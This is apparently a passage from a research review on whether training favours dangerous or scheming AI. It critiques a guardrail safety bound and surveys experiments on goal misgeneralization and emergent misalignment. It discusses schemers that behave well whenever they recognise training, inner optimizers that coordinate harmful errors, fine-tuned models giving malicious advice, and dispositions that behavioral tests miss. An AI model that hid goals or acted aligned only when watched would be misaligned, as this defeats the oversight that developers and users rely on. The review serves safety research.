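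They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen threshold, compared with a system that never answers. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Raising the probability of harm from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70, which counts as dangerous if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 1. These probabilities come from the posterior, so a hazard that the data do not reveal doesn't count. The definition also ignores the network's inner workings, so a schemer and a predictor with an unlucky pattern of errors are equally dangerous if deploying them has the same effect.

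Next, they sort predictors into loss bands, each of which contains all the predictors whose loss falls in one narrow interval. Two quantities describe these bands:

- R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band under the initialization distribution.
- C is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction in a band, at any step.

The proof is short. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is a weighted average over the bands in which it might be at that step:

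P(dangerous) = Σ P(band) × P(dangerous | band) ≤ Σ P(band) × C × R = C × R.

The last step uses the fact that the probabilities of the bands add up to 1. If R is 10⁻¹² and C is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most 10⁻⁹. If C is instead 10¹², the bound is 1, so the theorem doesn't limit the probability at all.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler result that does not use C, for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes about as safe. This result holds only in the limit, while the bound holds at every step of training, including the step where developers stop.

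### Where implicit bias enters

Under the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, training draws predictors from each band in proportion to their volume, so C is 1. Any bias from the optimizer's geometry or the order of learning can move C away from 1, and trained networks do differ from random ones that fit the same data.

Even a mild preference can make C very large if it acts on many weights at once. Suppose 40 weights have almost no effect on the loss. They start as independent draws from a bell curve centered on zero, and weight decay halves each of them. Networks in which all 40 are very close to zero become 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², times as common within their loss band. This would cancel the protection from an R of 10⁻¹² if the dangerous predictors were among these networks, but weight decay would make them rarer if they needed large values for these weights.

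Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training carries no signal about the consequences of the predictor's answers. The optimizer can favor dangerous predictors only by accident, for example if they have unusual gradients or lie in unusually flat regions. A C of 10¹² corresponds to about 40 bits of accidental information. They expect the number of bits to depend on how many separate errors the harm requires, not on the far larger number of questions the predictor can answer.

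They also define consequence-invariance as a symmetry. If we relabel future outcomes in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its relabeled version alike. In one of their examples, a number goes up or down by 1 at each step, and the released prediction influences the direction. The relabeling swaps up and down. A predictor with this symmetry must push as hard in one direction at 3 as in the other at −3, so it can't steer the number toward 5 from every starting point. It can still steer toward 0, which the relabeling leaves unchanged.

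This symmetry is a limited safeguard. The symmetry requirement applies to the training process, and individual predictors can still break the symmetry through ordinary errors. It also helps only where a harmful outcome has a counterpart with the same prior probability, and many real harms may not have one. Bengio and colleagues describe the requirement as strong and hard to check from a system's behavior.

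The theorem therefore assumes a bound on C without deriving one. Removing rewards for consequences plausibly removes one important cause of a large C. But the bias toward low-rank matrices and SGD's drift along sets of minima arise without any such reward. Bengio and colleagues still need to show that biases like these do not happen to favor dangerous predictors.

### Whether dangerous predictors are rare at low loss

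The argument for a small R starts with harms that no single mistake could cause. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 healthy users. Harming each user requires the guardrail to approve 100 harmful replies, so harming all of them requires 10,000 errors. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

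They present this number as an illustration and do not assume independence in the theorem. The assumption matters a great deal because the same weights produce every answer. A predictor that had never learned to recognize slow manipulation might make all 10,000 errors for that one reason. If one predictor in a million had this flaw, R would be at least 10⁻⁶. Valle Pérez and colleagues show how misleading it can be to assume independence, since random networks label handwritten digits correctly far more often than independent guesses would.

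An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric one. It treats the errors of each predictor in a band as a direction in a space with one dimension for each question. A dangerous predictor needs an unusually large share of its error in a few harm-related dimensions. If 100 of 10,000 dimensions relate to the harm, a random direction has on average 1% of its squared length in those 100. The appendix's formula gives a probability below 10⁻³¹³ that this share reaches 10%.

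This calculation treats all directions alike, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that its conclusion can fail if harmful errors lie along flat directions. This can easily happen because the training objective averages over questions. If one question has a ten-thousandth of the weight of another, a small error on it can be 100 times as large for the same increase in loss. Bengio and colleagues therefore require questions about safety to have a minimum total weight. But if these questions make up 1% of the objective, and a predictor gets only one in a million of them wrong, with 5 nats of extra loss on each, its total loss rises by just 5 × 10⁻⁸ nats.

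The guardrail can also fail in a simpler way, because the system withholds an answer only if the predicted risk is higher with the answer than without it. A predictor that ignores the effects of its own answers gives the same risk in both cases, so the system releases everything. If releasing accurate answers without a guardrail would cause enough harm, every accurate predictor with this flaw is dangerous. The training that Bengio and colleagues propose includes questions about the effects of released predictions, so the flaw would raise the loss. But these effects may be small and hard to learn, and if the network learned to answer ordinary questions first, predictors with this flaw could be common partway through training.

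R is also hard to estimate at low loss because it depends on the ratio of two tiny probabilities. Random weights almost never produce a predictor that is good at anything, so networks with very low loss are themselves extremely rare at initialization. Suppose a low-loss band has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. If the dangerous predictors in it have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰¹², the dangerous fraction is 10⁻¹², but if they have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰¹, it is 10%. It would be surprising if a random network carried out a complex harmful plan, but that is almost no evidence about which case is closer to the truth. Bengio and colleagues recognize that they need dangerous predictors to be rare within each band, but they support this with only an informal argument and a geometric model whose key exponent they assume.

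In the lowest bands, whether dangerous predictors are rare depends mostly on the posterior itself. Predictors there are close to it, so if deploying the posterior with the guardrail exceeded the harm threshold, most of them would probably be dangerous and R would be close to 1. The guardrail does not rule this out, because it checks one answer at a time. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects added up, the log-odds would rise by 10, multiplying the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues list the safety of the whole deployment under the posterior as a separate assumption that developers would have to check.

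The argument also depends on the starting distribution, and it excludes starting from a pretrained language model because such a model may already have learned to imitate human drives. Most current systems begin their later training from such a model, so the bound doesn't directly apply to them even if R is tiny for random weights.

### The reply about inner optimizers

An inner optimizer is a part of a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve some aim. One might form even though training never rewarded that aim. Bengio and colleagues answer that the bound does not depend on what produces the harmful answers, because an inner optimizer could cause harm only by producing a coordinated pattern of underestimated risks, and R already counts every predictor that does so.

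R counts these predictors, but that does not show that they are rare. An inner optimizer would be a single mechanism that coordinates many errors, and multiplying separate probabilities fails in such cases. It could also make its errors only on the few questions that matter, where they would add little to the average loss. Unlike a schemer that earns full reward, it would still incur some penalty in training, because every departure from the posterior raises the objective.

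The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't store a plan while in use. For harder questions, the system generates explanatory statements and has the predictor assign a probability to each. An inner optimizer would then have to reveal its aim in these statements or make false ones fit together, since the objective penalizes inconsistency. But a fixed policy in the weights could coordinate answers without memory. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network might encode beliefs that never appear in its verbal explanations.

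### How one could test the bound

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither R nor C can be computed in practice, but they propose a way to refute the claim that R is small. Researchers would train many predictors from independent random starts to find the loss bands in which training tends to end, then search those bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would count against the claim, but a search that found none would not confirm it.

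The search would have to determine whether dangerous predictors exist and estimate how common they are. An adversary can often build a bad network at nearly the same loss as a good one, as the sabotaged language model and the poisoned image classifier showed. Wang-Landau sampling is closer to what the test needs, but so far researchers have mostly used it on small networks. Volume comparisons like the one by Scherlis and Belrose could also help, but comparing one pair of networks doesn't measure what fraction of a whole loss band is dangerous.

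We could estimate the probability of a dangerous result directly by repeating the training run many times, without separating R from C. If 1,000 independent runs produced no dangerous predictor, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the probability is below about 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 10⁻⁹ would take about 3 billion runs, and we would need a reliable way to test each predictor for danger.

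A test of C looks more practical. Bengio and colleagues suggest choosing a measurable stand-in for danger and comparing predictors with similar loss. If gradients, curvature or the optimizer's state reveal which predictors have the chosen property, training could be favoring or disfavoring it. A first attempt could use small networks, though a negative result for one stand-in would not rule out a large C for real harms.

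LawZero's public descriptions vary in how much they claim. *The Case for Scientist AI* concludes that the training "does not produce a schemer", which is more than the theorem establishes. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) more carefully describes a formal case that rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one component of a larger safety system, alongside independent verification and operational controls. Those safeguards could still help if C turned out to be large.

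## What experiments show about the goals and dispositions training favors

The simplicity argument for schemers depends on training favoring goals that take few bits to describe. Researchers have trained agents on tasks that fit several goals and observed which one the agents pursued, but nobody has measured the description length of a goal inside a trained network. Training often favored the goal that was easiest to compute from the agent's inputs and starting weights, which is not necessarily the one with the shortest description.

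### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, which in training always stood next to the end wall. The agent learned to move right. When they put the coin elsewhere, it still avoided the hazards but usually ran past the coin.

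Such an agent still gets many coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

Langosco and colleagues then tested where the agent was heading by letting it pass through the end wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin did not noticeably change them. So the actor had learned to move right and the critic to value the wall. This agent had no single goal stored in one place, which fits Belrose and Pope's doubts about a goal slot. The result is weak evidence about much larger systems.

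The bias toward moving right was easy to overcome. Generalization improved greatly when 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 45% of such levels, as in the replication, it would have lost less than 1% of its reward by always moving right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. But in a maze game, Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained to find cheese near one corner kept using the location as a guide until the cheese was spread over quite a large area in training.

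"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" suggests that an agent might learn a substitute goal because the substitute depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. In one of the paper's games, agents needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. After training with twice as many chests as keys, they went out of their way to collect every key, even when there were twice as many keys as chests. The goal "collect keys" is no shorter to state than "open chests", but keys were scarce in training, so collecting them nearly always led to reward.

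### Preferring a color that the agent cannot see

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for color over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find a yellow line in a simplified maze and found a different explanation. Digital images store red, green and blue in separate channels, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find the line using either the red or the green channel alone. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, although they differed only in random seed. An agent that relies on the green channel can see both objects, but one that relies on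 the red channel can't easily see the green line.

Against a black background, roughly half the agents preferred a red line and half preferred a green one. An agent's preference between the two explained 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line, so the choice of color channel accounts for much, but not all, of the apparent interest in color.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found several with unique preferences. For example, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Someone who trained ten agents would have about a 2% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 500 runs. If large models have similar outliers, a few training runs would probably not produce one.

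### When a simpler policy beats the best one

In these mazes, the simplicity of a goal in words is a poor guide to what an agent learns. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, instead measure the simplicity of a policy, the rule that turns what an agent observes into actions. They extend singular learning theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, which is the best achievable expected reward minus the policy's expected reward. The formula for the Bayesian posterior keeps its form, with n now counting episodes. Suppose the optimal policy has a local learning coefficient higher by Δλ, and a simpler policy has regret higher by ΔG. The simpler policy has more weight as long as

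n / ln n < Δλ / ΔG.

Training for longer eventually favors the optimal policy, but a developer may stop before then.

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In their main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The mouse's behavior changed in stages, with long plateaus between fairly sudden improvements. Across 25 training runs, the estimated coefficient rose at each stage:

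| Stage | Behavior | Average learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Head for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Go straight to the cheese | 329 |

With the last two coefficients, the formula favors the corner-seeking policy for about the first 20,000 episodes if the regret gap is 0.1, and about the first 250,000 if it is 0.01. These numbers are only illustrative, because rewards have no natural scale. Doubling every reward would leave the best policy unchanged, but it would double the regret gap and so roughly halve the number of episodes.

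The theorem concerns a Bayesian learner. Its main condition holds, for example, if actions have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy. Elliott and colleagues leave open how closely gradient descent follows the theorem. The stages also depend on the setting. When the mouse discounted later rewards less, it sometimes skipped the second stage, and when the cheese is placed uniformly at random, training puts no pressure on the mouse to favor the corner.

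In the final stage, the coefficient gradually fell while the policy barely changed. Training therefore seems to have kept moving toward simpler implementations of the same behavior, as we would expect if training also selects among networks that compute the same function.

Elliott and colleagues suggest that this trade-off could favor power-seeking, because acquiring resources in every environment might be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each. The mouse experiment doesn't test this. Its simpler policies also earn less reward, whereas a competent schemer would earn as much as an aligned system. When two systems have equal regret, the formula favors the one with the lower coefficient, and nobody knows whether that would be the schemer or the aligned system.

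### Goals trained one after another

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether an early goal survives later training. Their agents had to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They trained 12 agents on one object each and 96 on two objects in sequence, with 3 million steps per stage. They then placed every agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

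Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, but they mostly did. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, fitted to the agent's choices in some of the pairs. The scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

Values from the first stage usually persisted after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more strongly and learned less about the new one. Brown and Young reproduce these patterns with a model that gives each feature a value and treats an object's value as the sum. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the total reaches a target. In a simplified version, where all features learn equally fast and the target is 2, the results are:

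| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

After training on the red cross, the agent already gives the black cross a value of 1 for its shape, so training on the black cross has to add only 1 more, split between "black" and "cross". The agent therefore ends up valuing red more than black, even though it trained on black last. Each stage moves the values to the nearest point that satisfies the new goal, much as gradient descent in linear regression ends at the solution nearest to its start.

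The full model also allows agents to learn features at different speeds and features to affect one another. It has 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, including some that trained with distracting objects. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained on one goal, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. A version based only on the last goal did worse, but one that left out the order of the goals did almost as well as the full model, so which goals an agent had trained on mattered much more than their order.

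These agents relied more on shape than on color, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had seen with the yellow gem. Both studies used convolutional networks in mazes, so it is hard to predict which feature will be "simple" even in similar setups. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, and the results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that some preferences could change with a different seed.

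### Staying close to the starting model

For language models, the starting point contains far more than one earlier goal. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of teaching a model a new task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers from another source. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. When the two methods reached similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better. This held for a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and for a robot model that learned to pick up a can.

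Their explanation is that reinforcement learning selects, among the policies that solve the task, one whose outputs are close to the starting model's. Suppose the model gives answer A 30% of the time, B 10% and C 60%, and both A and B are correct. If we discard every C and keep the rest in proportion, we get 75% A and 25% B. This is the closest fully correct policy, with a KL divergence from the original of ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always give B moves the model 2.30 nats away.

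Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealized form of reinforcement learning reaches the correct policy closest to the original. This idealized form alternates between reweighting the model's answers by reward and fitting the model to the result. Ordinary small gradient steps don't do exactly this. If the three answers have separate adjustable scores, we calculate that A already makes up about 96% of the correct answers, rather than 75%, by the time the policy is 99% accurate. That policy is still much closer to the original than one that always gives B.

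In a small digit-recognition task, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much a network forgot, while the size of the weight change explained between 34% and 58%, depending on the norm. For language models, the divergence explained 71%. The learning algorithm seemed to matter less than the predictions the network ended up making. When Shenfeld and colleagues built the set of correct labels closest to the starting network's predictions, supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

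If the starting model already behaves as intended, this preference could help preserve that behavior, but it would also help preserve an unwanted disposition from earlier training. Because the divergence depends only on outputs for the training questions, it is the same for a schemer and an aligned model that answer all those questions the same way.

### Bad advice in one field

Fine-tuning can change a model far more than the task requires. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, a pattern they called emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues use this result to study inductive bias in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), noting that a preregistered survey of experts had failed to predict it.

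Researchers generated questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and extreme sports, each with a subtly wrong answer, and fine-tuned models of 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights on them. Every model tested became broadly misaligned. One recommended unnecessary surgery as a way for doctors to earn money, and others praised rule by AI. After training on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on around 60% of medical questions and gave misaligned answers to around 40% of general ones.

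A model could instead learn to give bad advice only on medical questions, but this was hard to achieve. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not work. The model still became broadly misaligned when one-sixth of the examples were bad. With few enough bad examples to prevent this, it hardly learned to give bad medical advice. Penalizing KL divergence from the original model on questions outside medicine did work.

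Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions using three kinds of fine-tuning. The simplest adds a trained vector to the activations at one layer. The others use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrix and trains a low-rank matrix that is added to it. For a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix, a rank-1 addition has 10,240 trainable numbers, compared with 26 million in the full matrix.

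| Measurement | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice on medical questions | About 60% | Up to 65% |
| Misaligned answers to general questions | About 40% | 0% |
| Lowest training loss after rescaling | Lower | Higher |
| Norm at which that loss occurs | Smaller | Typically larger |
| Rise in loss after a random perturbation | Smaller | Larger |
| Effect on predictions for pretraining text, at equal norm | Larger | Smaller |

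To measure efficiency, they multiplied each trained change by different factors and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice. To measure stability, they replaced the change x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random and perpendicular to x, and increased ε. The narrow solution's loss rose faster in all three setups. When they removed the penalty and kept training, the narrow models became broadly misaligned again.

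The general solution has a lower loss on the training data, so its smaller size and greater stability are not the only reasons training favors it. Minimizing the loss would be enough to select it, without any implicit bias. The lower loss could also explain why training returned to the general solution once the penalty was gone.

It is less clear why the general solution fits medical examples better. The narrow model has to recognize when a question is medical, and the log loss penalizes rare failures heavily. Suppose it gives the target word a probability of 0.9 when it recognizes a medical question and 0.001 on the 1% it misses. Its average loss is 0.173. A model that gives bad advice everywhere needs a probability of only 0.85 for a lower loss of 0.163. But language models are good at recognizing medical questions, so they may not miss enough of them for this to matter.

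The general solution needs a smaller change in the weights than the narrow one, but its outputs have about twice the KL divergence from the original model's, even on medical questions. The narrow solution is therefore closer to the original model by KL divergence, the measure that Shenfeld and colleagues use. Their results suggest that reinforcement learning might select the narrow solution more often, but the experiments by Soligo and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning.

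The effect on pretraining text suggests that the models had already learned a broad concept of misalignment in pretraining, which a small change could activate. Models trained on different datasets learned very similar directions for this concept (cosine similarity above 0.8), and removing the direction from one model also realigned models trained on other data. This supports Carlsmith's point that it may take few parameters to turn an existing concept into a goal, but it does not show that training on good data would activate the misalignment concept.

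In a November 2025 talk, Soligo and colleagues acknowledged that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they had not tested whether the measures predict how a model will generalize on a new task. They had also run no pretraining experiments to check where the concept comes from.

### Other explanations for the broad effect

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) might itself cause the broad change. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), from the research organization FAR.AI, proposes that LoRA leaves too little room to learn a new skill, so training amplifies an existing personality instead. The researchers trained models at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. As they had expected, misalignment was highest at ranks around 50 and lower at smaller and larger ranks.

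This evidence is weak, because only about 2% of answers were misaligned and most of the effect came from two questions. Some misalignment also remained at the highest ranks. Soligo and colleagues also found broad misalignment with full fine-tuning, which doesn't limit rank. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, where the FAR.AI account would predict little misalignment. So limited rank may strengthen the effect, but it can't be the only cause.

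A different path through training might also lead to a narrower solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained one 32-billion-weight model on a dataset of risky financial advice, using 29 schedules for changing the step size during training. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss was also better aligned. On the 24 questions from the original research, the alignment scores in such pairs differed by up to 17 points on a 100-point scale. With at least 200 questions, the largest difference was about 4 points, so most of the apparent difference was probably noise.

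Across these runs, lower training loss went with more misalignment, and the schedule made little further difference. This is evidence against a strong influence of the path training takes, but only for a narrow range of setups, since every run used LoRA and started from the same model.

The starting model had a clearer influence. On the larger question sets, the misaligned models' harmlessness scores correlated with the pretrained model's scores on the same questions, at about 0.3 on average. Zhang and colleagues could also predict 20% to 50% of the variation between questions from the model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning.

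Two other studies question how stable the phenomenon is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces the broad misalignment but finds that it depends on seemingly minor features of the data. A few good examples appeared to realign a model almost immediately, but this was largely because their answers differed in length from the bad ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment scores change substantially with the judge and the threshold, and that they can reflect a general loss of ability rather than misalignment. These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, but they matter less for the comparisons of training loss, which don't require a judge.

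### Two rules that fit the same training data

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) studies a case closer to a choice between solutions with equal training loss. Its small transformers classify sequences of brackets, and two rules classify all the training data perfectly. One rule is that the numbers of opening and closing brackets must be equal, and the other is that the brackets must be properly nested. The sequence ")(" satisfies only the first rule.

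Researchers estimated how each training example affects the local learning coefficient of each rule, then gave more weight to examples that would raise the coefficient of the unwanted rule. When they retrained models on the reweighted data, the share that learned each rule shifted as predicted. This supports the idea that training favors the rule with the lower coefficient. However, reweighting also changes the gradients throughout training, so it may have changed which rule the network learned first.

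A developer could separate the two bracket rules by adding ")(" to the training data, just as levels with the coin elsewhere separate moving right from seeking the coin. Such examples would not expose a schemer, because it would collect the coin on any level it recognized as training. None of these experiments tests whether training favors a hidden goal like this. The maze and CoinRun agents apparently did not understand that they were in training, and Soligo and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as obvious and non-deceptive.

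One of their results shows that a behavioral test can miss a disposition. With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but became broadly misaligned when the experimenters scaled up the trained weight change. The penalty had suppressed the general solution without removing it, and the models were not strategically concealing it.
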